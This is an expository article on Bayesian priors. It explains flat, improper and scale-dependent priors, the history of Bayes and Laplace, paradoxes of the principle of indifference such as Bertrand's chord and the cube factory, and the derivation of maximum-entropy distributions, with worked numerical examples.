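# Maximum-entropy and uninformative priors in Bayesian inference: how indifference biases results and how hierarchical models respond

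## Priors, posteriors and the problem of having no prior data

In Bayesian inference, an analyst describes uncertainty about an unknown quantity with a probability distribution and revises that distribution as data arrive. The distribution before the data is the prior, and the revised one is the posterior. The likelihood links the two. It is the probability of the observed data, viewed as a function of the unknown quantity. The method is named after Thomas Bayes, whose essay on the subject appeared in 1763, two years after his death.

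Most of the argument about Bayesian methods concerns the prior. Sometimes an analyst has good grounds for choosing one, such as earlier trials of the same drug. Often there are none, but the calculation still requires a prior, so the analyst uses a default. One common default gives every possibility equal probability. Another is the maximum-entropy distribution, roughly the most spread-out distribution that meets the constraints the analyst states. There are also formal rules for building an "uninformative" prior, which is meant to affect the result as little as possible. Each of these can shift the result in a direction the analyst did not intend.

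### Bayes' theorem and one update

Write θ for the unknown quantity, y for the data and p for a probability density. Bayes' theorem is then

p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) p(θ) / ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) dθ.

In Bayes' theorem, the numerator is the likelihood times the prior. The denominator does not depend on θ and only scales the result so that its total probability is one. The posterior is therefore proportional to the prior times the likelihood, and this form is enough for most purposes.

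Suppose a treatment succeeds in 7 of 10 patients and θ is its long-run success rate. The likelihood is proportional to θ⁷(1−θ)³. With a flat prior, which has constant density between 0 and 1, the posterior has the same shape as the likelihood. This posterior is a beta distribution. A Beta(a, b) distribution has density proportional to θ^(a−1)(1−θ)^(b−1) and mean a/(a+b), so the flat prior is Beta(1, 1). A Beta(a, b) prior with y successes in n trials gives a Beta(a+y, b+n−y) posterior. Here the posterior is Beta(8, 4), with mean 8/12, or about 0.667.

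The observed rate was 0.7, so the flat prior has moved the estimate a little. *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) explains this shift by writing the posterior mean as a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed rate, with weights (a+b)/(a+b+n) and n/(a+b+n). Here the prior mean of 0.5 gets weight 2/12 and the observed rate gets 10/12. The flat prior therefore changes the mean exactly as two extra patients would, one a success and one a failure.

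A stronger prior has more influence on the posterior. An analyst whose earlier evidence amounts to Beta(20, 20), as if 20 of 40 previous patients had recovered, gets a posterior of Beta(27, 23), with mean 0.54. With 700 successes in 1,000 patients, however, the flat prior would give a mean of 0.700 and the stronger prior 0.692. Sosa and colleagues state the general result that, as data accumulate, the posterior settles around the value the data favour, provided that the prior is continuous and positive near the truth. They note an exception in hypothesis testing, where the prior keeps its influence even in large samples.

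### Estimates with a normal error, and priors that do not add up to one

Many studies report an estimate y with a standard error s, and it is often reasonable to treat y as normally distributed around the true effect θ with standard deviation s. Suppose the prior for θ is N(0, t²), a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation t. The posterior is then also normal, with

mean = y·t²/(t²+s²) and variance = s²t²/(t²+s²).

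The fraction t²/(t²+s²) lies between 0 and 1, so the prior pulls the estimate toward zero, and it pulls hardest when t is small compared with s. Take a tutoring programme that appears to raise test scores by 8 points, with a standard error of 4:

| Prior standard deviation t | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| 40 | 7.9 | 4.0 |
| t → ∞ | 8.0 | 4.0 |

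As t goes to infinity, the posterior approaches N(y, s²). A constant prior density on the whole real line gives the same posterior, because the posterior is then the rescaled likelihood. Its central 95% runs from about 0.2 to 15.8, which is also the usual 95% confidence interval. This match is one reason people think of the flat prior as no prior at all.

A constant density on the whole line is not a probability distribution, because its total mass is infinite rather than one, whatever the constant. Statisticians call such a prior improper. Bayes' theorem can still work with an improper prior because the constant appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, but the denominator must be finite, which depends on the data. For a success rate θ, the improper prior 1/(θ(1−θ)) and 7 successes in 10 trials give a Beta(7, 3) posterior, whose mean is 0.7. With 10 successes in 10,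 the product of prior and likelihood is θ⁹/(1−θ), the area under that curve is infinite, and no posterior exists. An analyst who uses an improper prior therefore has to check that the posterior exists for each dataset.

The N(0, 40²) prior in the table assigns a probability of one half to the programme changing scores by more than 27 points in either direction. As the prior gets wider, the probability of any fixed range, such as effects under 100 points, shrinks toward zero. Nobody would choose such a prior to describe their beliefs about tutoring, but the data here are informative enough that it makes little difference.

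### Flat on which scale?

A density changes shape when the quantity it describes changes scale. Let x be a one-to-one function of θ. The probability in a small interval of θ must equal the probability in the matching interval of x, so

p(x) = p(θ) · |dθ/dx|.

Let θ be a success rate with a flat prior on (0, 1), and let x = θ², the chance that two patients, treated independently, both recover. Then θ = √x and dθ/dx = 1/(2√x), so the density of x is 1/(2√x), which falls from 5 at x = 0.01 to 0.5 at x = 1. The flat prior on θ therefore gives x a probability of 0.5 of lying below 0.25, whereas a flat prior on x would give a probability of 0.25.

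Another analyst might care mainly about pairs of patients and put the flat prior on x. This is equivalent to a density of 2θ on the success rate, or Beta(2, 1). After 7 successes in 10, the posterior is Beta(9, 4), with mean 0.692, compared with 0.667 for the first analyst. Both started from a flat prior and saw the same ten patients. The difference comes entirely from the scale on which each prior is flat, because Bayes' theorem gives the same posterior whether an analyst converts a given prior to the new scale before or after the update. Calling a prior "flat" is therefore incomplete without naming the scale.

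### How Bayes and Laplace came to the uniform prior

In *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances*, Bayes set out to find the chance that an event of unknown probability has a probability between two stated values, given how often it has happened and failed to happen. Richard Price, the moral philosopher who sent the essay to the Royal Society, explains in his covering letter that Bayes at first assumed the probability was as likely to lie in one interval as in any other of the same length. Bayes later doubted that everyone would find this assumption reasonable, so he removed it from the mathematics.

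Bayes imagined someone throwing a ball onto a level table, where it is equally likely to stop in any two areas of equal size, and drawing a line through the point where it stops. A second ball is then thrown n times, and each throw counts as a success if the ball stops on a given side of the line. The chance of success is unknown, but the first throw gives it a uniform distribution. Stigler (2018), in *Richard Price, the First Bayesian*, gives the posterior in modern notation as Beta(p+1, q+1) after p successes and q failures, which is the update worked above.

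The harder step was to extend this to events that have nothing to do with tables, which Bayes defended in a note. On the table, before any ball is thrown, every number of successes from 0 to n has the same probability, 1/(n+1). Bayes wrote that we likewise have no reason to expect one count more than another for an event about which we "absolutely know nothing", so the same rule should apply. Fienberg (2006), in *When Did Bayesian Inference Become “Bayesian”?*, points out that Bayes argues from the distribution of the counts, and that many later writers mistook this for the principle of insufficient reason, which gives equal probability to possibilities that no evidence distinguishes.

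The distinction has some force. Counts of recovered patients stay the same whether one describes the treatment by θ or by θ², so the scholium avoids the ambiguity of scale. If every count is equally probable for all n, the prior must also be uniform, because the chance of n successes in n trials is the average of θⁿ under the prior, and the uniform distribution is the only one on (0, 1) for which that average is always 1/(n+1). But the scholium still relies on judging outcomes equally probable, with counts now taking the place of values of θ. Ritov (2025), in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data*, reads the essay even more strictly, holding that Bayes's uniform prior described a physical mechanism and that his result is relevant only where the mechanism justifies that prior.

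Pierre-Simon Laplace developed a similar method independently. According to Stigler (1986), in *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability*, that memoir was the first widely read presentation of the method. Laplace took the posterior to be proportional to the likelihood, which amounts to assuming a uniform prior. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, he added that when the possible causes are unequally probable beforehand, one must also multiply by their prior probabilities. His best-known application, in the same book, is that if an event has happened n times without fail, its probability of happening next time is (n+1)/(n+2), the mean of the Beta(n+1, 1) posterior. Counting 1,826,213 days since the start of recorded history, Laplace put the odds on tomorrow's sunrise at 1,826,214 to one, but added that they are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what causes the days.

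Laplace's older *Mémoire sur les probabilités* (1781) has a less famous example that is more useful here. Two players, A and B, are of unknown skill. We have no reason to favour either, so the probability that A wins the first game is 1/2. The probability that A wins the first ten games depends on what we assume about their skill. If they are equally skilled, it is 1/2¹⁰, about 0.001. If one player wins 60% of games but we do not know which, it is the average of 0.6¹⁰ and 0.4¹⁰, about 0.003. If every degree of inequality is equally possible, Laplace's formula gives 1/11, about ninety times the first answer. A known probability of one half and a flat prior over an unknown probability therefore give the same probability for one game but very different probabilities for ten, though either might pass as a description of ignorance.

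Price had a different worry, that a flat prior presupposes one has already thought of the event. As Stigler recounts, Price imagined a person new to the world seeing the sun for the first time. He held that no uniform prior could describe that person's state beforehand, since the sun was one of infinitely many things that might have appeared. He therefore used the first sunrise only to establish the question of whether the sun would return, and counted only its returns as data.

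### What a prior is for

In the nineteenth century, George Boole, John Venn and others attacked priors based on indifference. Fienberg writes that the search for a prior that truly reflects ignorance continues today, with each proposal soon running into some inconsistency. A disagreement about what a prior is supposed to be underlies this search.

For a subjective Bayesian, the prior is somebody's belief. It needs no further justification if the person's beliefs are coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability, and the person updates them by Bayes' theorem. Objective Bayesians want more, but not all want the same thing. *Generalizing Information to the Evolution of Rational Belief* (2019) gives the philosophical version, in which anyone with the same evidence must hold the same rational belief. *Sampling from a Bayesian Menu* (2011) describes a more practical version, in which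 the objective prior is a generic device that no one need believe. It is justified by producing calibrated statements, so that things given a probability of 95% turn out true about 95% of the time. An analyst could accept the second version and reject the first.

James Berger, a leading objective Bayesian, thinks a completely coherent objective method is unattainable. In *The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis* (Berger, 2004), he says he believes that one can often find a best default for a well-specified problem, and that the profession should agree on a convention for other problems. Much of his case for objective methods is practical. He recalls a fuel-efficiency study with about 3,000 parameters, some of which had effectively no data, so the team had to elicit priors from engineers. Even after extensive training, the engineers were far too confident, and different experts' priors almost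 never overlapped. The team used objective priors for the great majority of the parameters.

Ritov agrees that people can't form honest beliefs about thousands of parameters. He thinks formal priors can produce good procedures, but that a posterior doesn't express a belief if its prior doesn't. He makes an exception when all reasonable priors lead to practically the same posterior, since it then matters little where the prior came from.

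How much the rest of the dispute matters in practice depends on how common that exception is. In *Kinds of Bayesians*, a comment on papers by Berger and the subjectivist Michael Goldstein, Kass (2006) thought it very likely that the two would reach similar conclusions from the same data. That is plausible for experienced statisticians with a reasonable amount of data for each unknown, but less so when data are thin or the unknowns are many. *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood* (2017) argues that nobody can judge a prior's influence without looking at the likelihood. With ten patients and a single unknown success rate, two flat priors gave results 0.025 apart. In other problems the choice of prior matters more, and the analyst needs to know what prior to use when there is nothing to base it on and how much that choice changes the result.

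## Equal probabilities and the choice of how to divide the possibilities

The oldest default is to treat every possibility alike, and Laplace built it into his definition of probability. He reduced a question to a number of "equally possible" cases, meaning cases about which we are equally undecided, and defined the probability of an event as the share of those cases in which it happens. The economist John Maynard Keynes, who criticized this rule, named it the "principle of indifference" in 1921. In his version, if we know of no reason to assert one alternative rather than another, then relative to that knowledge they have equal probability.

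Laplace's definition seems circular, because possibility does not come in degrees and "equally possible" therefore seems to mean "equally probable". Keynes's wording refers to reasons instead, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out that it covers two different situations. In one, we have no evidence about the alternatives, which rarely happens outside artificial examples. In the other, our evidence bears on them equally, and it is hard to say what "equally" means there without using probabilities.

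### Why it works for dice and cards

Two dice can land in 36 ways. Six of these give a total of seven and one gives a total of two, so a seven is six times as likely. The philosopher of science John Norton argues in *Problems for Probability* that this calculation rests on a positive physical reason to expect each face equally often, and not just on having no reason to favor one. People make dice as near-perfect cubes and throw them hard.

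The physicist Edwin Jaynes explained the case of cards somewhat differently. A question about poker hands doesn't specify the order of the deck before the shuffle. Jaynes (1973) argued in *The Well-Posed Problem* that if the question has a definite answer, the answer can't depend on that order, and that only equal probabilities for all deals meet this condition. He did not think this proved that the hands must come up equally often. If they don't, the chance of a given hand depends on the deck's starting order, and we say the deck was badly shuffled.

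### Dividing the possibilities differently

Norton uses Keynes's example of a book we have not seen. We have no more reason to think that its cover is red than that it is not red, so indifference gives red a probability of 1/2. The same reasoning gives black and blue 1/2 each. These colours exclude one another, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, but here they add up to 3/2.

The natural repair is to divide the possibilities as finely as possible and apply indifference only to the finest division. For two tossed coins, we split "one head" into its two arrangements and give 1/4 to each of the four outcomes. One head then has probability 1/2, rather than the 1/3 it would get if we treated no heads, one head and two heads as equally likely. Norton objects that the finer division is right because the tosses are fair and independent, not because it is finer. If the coins are on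 display in a collector's case, the collector probably wants to show both sides, so one head is close to certain.

All three of these answers come up in physics. Suppose that two particles can each be in either of two states, and we want the probability that they are in different ones. The most obvious division, into four equally probable labelled arrangements, gives 1/2, but no known particle follows this rule. Photons, in the simplest case, have only three equally probable arrangements, which gives 1/3. Two electrons cannot share a state, which gives 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that each of these counting rules comes from applying indifference to a different division of the possibilities, and that nobody could have worked out beforehand which particles follow which rule.

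Often the possibilities have no finest division. The colours of visible light, for example, span a continuous range of wavelengths from about 400 to 700 nanometres, and any interval of that range can be divided further. We could instead give equal probability to equal intervals of wavelength, so that the band from 400 to 500 nanometres gets 1/3. But we could also use equal intervals of frequency, which is inversely proportional to wavelength. The same band covers 150 of the roughly 320 terahertz in the visible range, so its probability would then be about 0.47.

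Norton also gives an example with only 13 possibilities, the squares of a diamond-shaped board whose five rows have 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1 squares. Somebody has picked a square, and we don't know how. If each row gets probability 1/5, the single squares at the top and bottom get 1/5 each. Both lie in the central column, so that column gets at least 2/5. But by symmetry we have as much reason to give each column 1/5. The finest division, with 1/13 for each square, settles this case only if the squares are the right units, and they would not be if the person had picked a row first.

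### The cube factory

The same conflict arises in a well-known example that the Stanford Encyclopedia adapts from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. A factory makes cubes with edges of up to 2 cm, and we know nothing else about its output. What is the probability that the next cube has an edge of 1 cm or less?

If the side lengths of the factory's cubes are uniform between 0 and 2 cm, the probability that a cube has sides of 1 cm or less is 1/2. Those cubes have faces of 1 cm² or less, so if face area is uniform between 0 and 4 cm², the probability is 1/4. If volume is uniform between 0 and 8 cm³, it is 1/8. The three descriptions pick out the same cubes, and our ignorance is the same under each.

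This is the change of scale from the previous section. A prior that is flat in l^k, where l is the edge length, has a density proportional to l^(k−1) in l and gives edges up to 1 cm a probability of (1/2)^k. Since k can be any positive number, any probability between 0 and 1 results from some choice of scale.

### Bertrand's chord

The most famous example comes from *Calcul des probabilités* (1889) by the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. Someone draws a chord of a circle at random. How likely is it to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle? If the circle has radius R, the chord is longer exactly when its midpoint is less than R/2 from the centre.

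If one end of the chord is fixed and its angle with the tangent at that end is uniform between 0 and 180 degrees, the chord is longer than the side of the inscribed equilateral triangle when the angle falls in the middle 60 degrees, so the probability is 1/3. If the direction is fixed and the distance from the centre is uniform between 0 and the radius, the probability is 1/2. If the midpoint is uniform over the area of the circle, the probability is 1/4, because the midpoints of the longer chords fill a disc with half the radius and therefore a quarter of the area.

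*The Principles of Probability* (2025) argues that the principle of indifference implies only that the distribution of the chord must look the same after a rotation of the circle. All three of Bertrand's answers meet this condition, as does every other probability from 0 to 1, so the result is a paradox only if one expects a single answer.

### Calling the question ill-posed

Bertrand himself concluded that none of the three answers is right or wrong and that the question is badly posed. Many later writers agree. Marinoff (1994), in *A Resolution of Bertrand's Paradox*, argues that the original wording is vague and that each clear version of the question has its own consistent answer. *Bertrand 'paradox' reloaded* (2015) goes further and rejects the word "paradox". It treats the problem as ordinary statistics, using some chords from an unknown generator to infer which generator produced them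 and predict the next ones. This approach is sound, but it requires data, and the principle of indifference is meant for situations without any.

Van Fraassen objected to the whole approach. The principle of indifference was meant to turn an incomplete description into a definite problem, so we don't need it if somebody tells us which quantity is uniform. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel develops this objection in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* (2007). He argues that not knowing how the chord was chosen is more of the ignorance the principle is supposed to handle, so one should be able to spread probability over the methods too. In one of his examples, equal weight on Bertrand's three methods gives 13/36, or about 0.36. But the result depends on which methods are included, and Marinoff distinguished seven and allowed that there may be infinitely many.

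Bertrand's problem returns if we try to avoid choosing a list of possibilities by averaging over all possible probability distributions for the chord. The average requires a distribution over those distributions, and Shackel argues that there is no natural uniform one, so we must choose one, and different choices give different answers.

### Letting symmetry fix the answer

Jaynes thought Bertrand's question had one answer. He imagined tossing long straws onto a circle drawn on the floor. Bertrand did not specify which way the observer faces, how big the circle is or exactly where it lies, so any definite answer must be the same whatever these details are.

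Rotation implies that only the distance of the chord's midpoint from the centre matters. Let F(t) be the probability that this distance is at most a fraction t of the radius. For scale, draw a smaller circle inside the first, with the same centre and a fraction a of its radius. A straw that crosses the smaller circle has the same midpoint in both. Considering only such straws, the problem looks exactly like the original one, so

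F(at) / F(a) = F(t).

The solutions are F(t) = t^q, with q any positive number. The probability of a longer chord is F(1/2) = (1/2)^q, the same family of answers as for the cubes. Uniform distance gives q = 1 and uniform midpoints give q = 2. The distribution behind Bertrand's 1/3 does not belong to the family, because chords with uniform directions from the edge of one circle do not have uniform directions from the edge of a smaller circle inside it.

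The value of q follows from requiring that the probabilities stay the same when the circle moves slightly. Among straws that cross both the old circle and the new one and lie in a given direction, the move changes every distance from the centre by the same amount. The probabilities therefore stay the same only if the density of the distance is constant, which means q = 1 and the answer is 1/2.

Jaynes and his colleague Charles Tyler tested this by tossing broom straws from a standing position onto a 5-inch circle. The lengths of 128 chords fitted the predicted distribution very closely. Jaynes argued that the fit was not luck, because straws that followed any other distribution would have to behave differently on different circles, and a person who can barely hit the circle lacks the skill to make them do that.

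Jaynes pointed out limits to this argument. In a puzzle from the mathematician Richard von Mises, a mixture of wine and water is at least half wine, and we want the probability that it is at least three-quarters wine. The answer is 1/2 if we assume that the proportion of wine is uniformly distributed, but 1/3 if we assume that the ratio of water to wine is. Jaynes could not see how to apply his method to this problem without ambiguity. He suggested that the problem leaves so much unstated that no distribution can respect every symmetry.

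A more damaging criticism comes from Drory (2015), *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, which shows that symmetries of rotation, scale and position can support each of Bertrand's answers, depending on how the chord is chosen. For example, a thrown dart could mark the midpoint of each chord. The dart stays where it is if the circle moves, so symmetry of position requires a uniform density over the circle's area, and the answer is 1/4. Drory also stood a pointed stick on the circumference and let it fall. Of 700 releases, 363 fell across the circle, and 123 of those gave a chord longer than the side of the inscribed triangle. That share, 0.339, is close to 1/3 and about six standard errors below 1/2. Jaynes's experiment with tossed straws and Drory's with falling sticks therefore each confirm the answer for one way of choosing a chord.

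Shackel reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Jaynes's step about position relies on a single straight line that cuts two circles at once, but Bertrand's question does not link the chords of one circle to those of another. In Shackel's view, Jaynes solved a narrower problem than Bertrand's. Shackel and Rowbottom argue in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle* that the principle of maximum entropy does no better than indifference here.

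### Where the dispute stands

For a continuous quantity, every exact value has probability zero, so indifference has to apply to ranges of values, and calling two ranges equal requires a measure of their size. Lengths and areas have familiar measures, but Shackel finds no natural one for the set of chords. Shackel concludes that the paradox refutes the general principle of indifference, at least for anyone who accepts the usual rule that the probabilities of infinitely many separate events can be summed. Shackel's 2024 book, also called *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, proposes a more general principle about evidence that would limit when indifference applies.

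The physicists Diederik Aerts and Massimiliano Sassoli de Bianchi defend indifference in *Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox* (2014). In their account, the question must first specify what is being thrown, such as a stick or a pair of pebbles, which fixes the geometry. "At random" then means averaging over every way of throwing it. Replying to Shackel's book, Sassoli de Bianchi's *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox* (2026) proves that this average is unique if the weighting over ways of throwing stays the same when equal-sized cells of the range are shuffled. Each cell must then receive the same average probability, so the result is uniform.

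The same paper also proves, in support of Shackel's position, that no distribution is unchanged both by shuffling equal cells and by stretching some parts of the range while squeezing others. Ignorance alone therefore cannot determine the measure of size, which has to come from a model of the thing being thrown. Sassoli de Bianchi considers it largely a matter of taste whether to then call the paradox solved or the question incomplete.

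So the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both accept that the principle of indifference needs a measure of size from somewhere else, and they differ over whether that need means the principle has failed. For tossed straws, the physical set-up supplies the measure. In the cube factory nothing supplies it, because we know nothing about how the machines work. Dividing the possibilities into equal cells of length gives a probability of 1/2, dividing them into equal cells of volume gives 1/8, and Sassoli de Bianchi's theorem holds for either division.

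Norton would give up the probabilities instead. He accepts that we should not prefer one possibility without a reason, but denies that our attitude must then be a probability. He proposes that complete ignorance gives every uncertain outcome the same degree of support, so that "one head" has no more support than "heads then tails". This removes the contradictions, but it leaves no prior for Bayes' theorem, which needs additive probabilities. Other critics of indifference would use a range of probabilities, perhaps the whole interval from 0 to 1. Anyone who wants a single posterior still has to choose a scale.

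### What the choice does to a posterior

Suppose that we measure one of the factory's cubes and get 1.0 cm, with a normal measurement error of standard deviation s. The likelihood is the same whichever scale we prefer. With a prior that is flat in the k-th power of the edge, the posterior density is proportional to

l^(k−1) · exp(−(l − 1)² / (2s²)), for l between 0 and 2 cm.

The table gives the results for a rough ruler, with s = 0.5 cm, and for a better one, with s = 0.05 cm.

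| Prior flat in | P(edge ≤ 1 cm) before measuring | Posterior mean, s = 0.5 | P(edge ≤ 1 cm), s = 0.5 | Posterior mean, s = 0.05 | P(edge ≤ 1 cm), s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.50 | 1.00 cm | 0.50 | 1.000 cm | 0.50 |
| Face area | 0.25 | 1.19 cm | 0.32 | 1.003 cm | 0.48 |
| Volume | 0.125 | 1.32 cm | 0.20 | 1.005 cm | 0.46 |

With the rough ruler, the flat prior on volume raises the estimate by 0.32 cm, about two-thirds of the measurement error. Without any information about the factory, an analyst using this prior would report that the cube is probably well over 1 cm, while one using a flat prior on length would consider it equally likely to be over or under 1 cm.

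The better ruler almost removes the gap between the means, because the prior's effect depends only on how much the prior varies over the edge lengths that the measurement leaves plausible. The rough ruler leaves almost the whole range plausible, and l² rises from 0 to 4 over that range. The better ruler leaves roughly 0.9 to 1.1 cm, where l² rises only from 0.81 to 1.21. When s is small, the prior shifts the mean by about (k−1)s² divided by the measured edge, which is 0.005 cm for volume with the better ruler. A hundred independent measurements with the rough ruler, averaging 1.0 cm, would reduce the gap about as much as one with the better ruler.

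More data reduce the effect of the choice of scale faster for some questions than for others. The shift in the mean shrinks with the square of the error, but the shift in the probability that the edge is at most 1 cm shrinks in proportion to the error. With the better ruler, that probability still runs from 0.46 to 0.50, depending on the scale. Before the choice of scale stops mattering, an inspector deciding whether a cube is undersized therefore needs more precise data than one estimating its edge.

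## Maximum entropy: from constraints to a distribution

Suppose a die has averaged 4.5 over a very long series of rolls, and we want a probability for each face on the next roll. The principle of indifference applies when nothing we know distinguishes the possibilities. Here we know the average, and equal probabilities are wrong because they imply an average of 3.5. But the average alone does not determine the probabilities. Infinitely many distributions have an average of 4.5, including one that gives 4 and 5 a probability of 1/2 each.

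Jaynes used this puzzle to illustrate a rule he had proposed earlier, that among all the distributions that agree with what we know, we should choose the one with the greatest entropy. Jaynes (1957), in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, called that distribution "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". The motive is caution. According to *Why maximize entropy?*, we should draw only the conclusions that the constraints force on us.

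### Shannon's measure of uncertainty

The entropy in Jaynes's rule comes from Claude Shannon, who was studying how much information a communication channel can carry and in 1948 needed a measure of the uncertainty in a probability distribution. For possibilities with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

with natural logarithms here and 0·log 0 counted as zero. If −log p measures how surprising an outcome of probability p is, then H is the average surprise. It is zero when one outcome is certain, 0.325 for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and 0.693 for a fair coin. For six possibilities it can't exceed log 6, or 1.792, which only equal probabilities reach.

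Shannon showed that, apart from a constant factor, only this formula meets three conditions. It is continuous, it grows with the number of equally probable outcomes, and it gives the same total when we split a choice into stages. For example, we could learn first whether a fair die shows a low number (1 to 3) or a high one (4 to 6), and then which of those three numbers it is. The two stages contribute log 2 and log 3, which add up to log 6, the entropy of the whole roll.

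Caticha, in *Lectures on Probability, Entropy and Statistical Physics*, presents this measure as a step toward a method that generalises Laplace's principle to cases where information favours some alternatives over others.

### Information the method can use

Maximum entropy can only use testable information. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, calls information about a quantity θ "testable" if, for any proposed distribution of θ, there is a procedure for deciding whether the distribution agrees with it. "θ is less than 6" is testable, and so is "there is at least a 90% probability that θ exceeds 10". Jaynes's example of untestable information is that Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that θ might be greater than 100. This might be relevant if we respect Jones's judgement, but we can't determine which distributions it rules out.

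Most of what analysts know before a study is more than nothing but less than an exact constraint. For example, an economist may think a tutoring programme is unlikely to have enormous effects. To use that belief in a maximum-entropy prior, the economist must express it as a constraint, such as a standard deviation of 8 points, and the method provides no way to choose that number.

### Deriving the distribution

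Suppose the information is that some function f has the average value F, so that Σ pᵢ f(xᵢ) = F. The probabilities must also add up to one. Lagrange's method for maximising under constraints adds each constraint to H with an unknown multiplier:

−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ + α(Σ pᵢ − 1) + λ(Σ pᵢ f(xᵢ) − F).

Setting the derivative with respect to each pᵢ to zero gives −log pᵢ − 1 + α + λf(xᵢ) = 0. Each pᵢ is therefore proportional to exp(λf(xᵢ)). The requirement that they add up to one fixes the scale:

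pᵢ = exp(λf(xᵢ)) / Z, with Z = Σ exp(λf(xᵢ)).

The stated average F equals the derivative of log Z with respect to λ, and this equation determines λ. Each further average adds a term λₖfₖ(xᵢ) to the exponent. If the stated averages contradict one another, no values of the multipliers satisfy the equations and the method yields no distribution, which Jaynes considered correct.

If we know only the list of possibilities, the λ term disappears and every probability is 1/n. The principle of indifference is therefore maximum entropy without constraints, and the result still depends on how we divide the possibilities. For the unseen book in the previous section, maximum entropy gives a red cover probability 1/2 if the list is "red, not red" and 1/4 if it is "red, black, blue, other".

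### The die that averages 4.5

For the die, f(i) = i. Let x = exp(λ), so that the probabilities are proportional to x, x², …, x⁶. We need the x that makes the average 4.5. Trying x = 1.4 gives an average of 4.42 and x = 1.5 gives 4.58, and closer trials give x = 1.449, or λ = 0.371. Each face is about 1.45 times as probable as the one before it.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
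| Equal probabilities (average 3.5) | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 1.792 |
| Maximum entropy (average 4.5) | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 | 1.614 |
| Rising in equal steps (average 4.5) | 0.024 | 0.081 | 0.138 | 0.195 | 0.252 | 0.310 | 1.595 |

The last row is another distribution that meets the same constraint, and its entropy is only slightly lower.

A maximum-entropy distribution can serve as a prior or be used directly for prediction. Jaynes's 1968 paper does both for an impurity atom that can sit at many sites along a crystal. The atom's position is written as an angle, and earlier X-ray measurements show a mild preference for some sites, with the cosine of the angle averaging 0.3. The method then gives λ = 0.63. The chance that a neutron is reflected depends on the squared sine of the angle, which has an expected value of 0.48, close to the 0.50 that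 equal probabilities give. If the average cosine had been 0.95, the expected squared sine would have been 0.09. In the first case, the squared sine has a standard deviation of 0.35, so anything from 0.13 to 0.83 is reasonably likely. Jaynes concluded that the method makes reliable predictions only for quantities whose maximum-entropy distribution is sharply peaked. Large physical systems have such peaks, with relative widths of around 10⁻¹², but a die or a single success rate does not.

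### Constraints that produce familiar priors

The same derivation works for a continuous quantity if we replace the sums with integrals and, for now, choose the scale of x beforehand. Fixing the average of x adds a term λx to the exponent. For a positive quantity, the density is therefore proportional to exp(λx), and setting the mean to μ gives λ = −1/μ. This is the exponential distribution. If x can take any real value and we fix both its mean and variance, the exponent contains terms in x and x², and completing the square gives a normal distribution.

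| What the analyst states | Maximum-entropy distribution |
|---|---|
| x lies between a and b | Uniform |
| x is positive, with mean μ | Exponential, density exp(−x/μ)/μ |
| x is any real number, with mean μ and standard deviation σ | Normal, N(μ, σ²) |
| x is 0, 1, 2, … with mean μ | Geometric |
| x is between 0 and 1, with given averages of log x and log(1−x) | Beta |
| x is any real number, with nothing else or only the mean known | None |

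In the last case entropy can grow without limit, and the density flattens toward the improper prior of the first section.

The N(0, 8²) prior for the tutoring programme is therefore what an analyst gets by specifying only a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 8. It still includes strong assumptions that the analyst never stated. A distribution with a given mean and standard deviation can have up to 1/9 of its probability at three or more standard deviations from the mean, but the normal distribution has only 0.27% there. An analyst who adopts it has nearly ruled out effects above 24 points, which few people intend when they state a standard deviation.

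### Counting the ways a distribution can arise

In 1962, Graham Wallis suggested to Jaynes an argument for maximising entropy that does not rely on the concept of uncertainty. Suppose we divide the total probability into N tiny equal pieces and throw them blindfolded into boxes of equal size, one for each possibility. If the resulting shares disagree with our information, we discard them and start again. We should adopt the distribution that this procedure produces most often.

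N pieces can land with n₁ in the first box, n₂ in the second, and so on, in W = N!/(n₁!n₂!…) ways. With six pieces and three boxes, 90 of the 729 possible sequences of throws put two pieces in each box, 60 put three in the first, two in the second and one in the third, and only one puts all six in the first. As N grows, (log W)/N approaches the entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of pieces in box i. For large N, the distribution with the greatest entropy among those that satisfy the constraint is therefore the one that can arise in the most ways.

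Jaynes made the same count for real experiments. If we repeat an experiment M times, more sequences produce the maximum-entropy frequencies than any other set of frequencies. The ratio of the number of sequences that produce them to the number that produce a distribution with lower entropy H′ grows roughly as exp(M(H − H′)), where H is the maximum entropy. The two distributions with average 4.5 in the table differ in entropy by 0.018, so over 1,000 rolls, tens of millions of times as many sequences match the maximum-entropy frequencies as match the frequencies that rise in equal steps.

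Both versions rely on indifference. Wallis's boxes are all the same size, and Jaynes's count gives every sequence of rolls the same weight. If the boxes had unequal relative sizes mᵢ, the same limit would give −Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/mᵢ), and the most frequent result would change.

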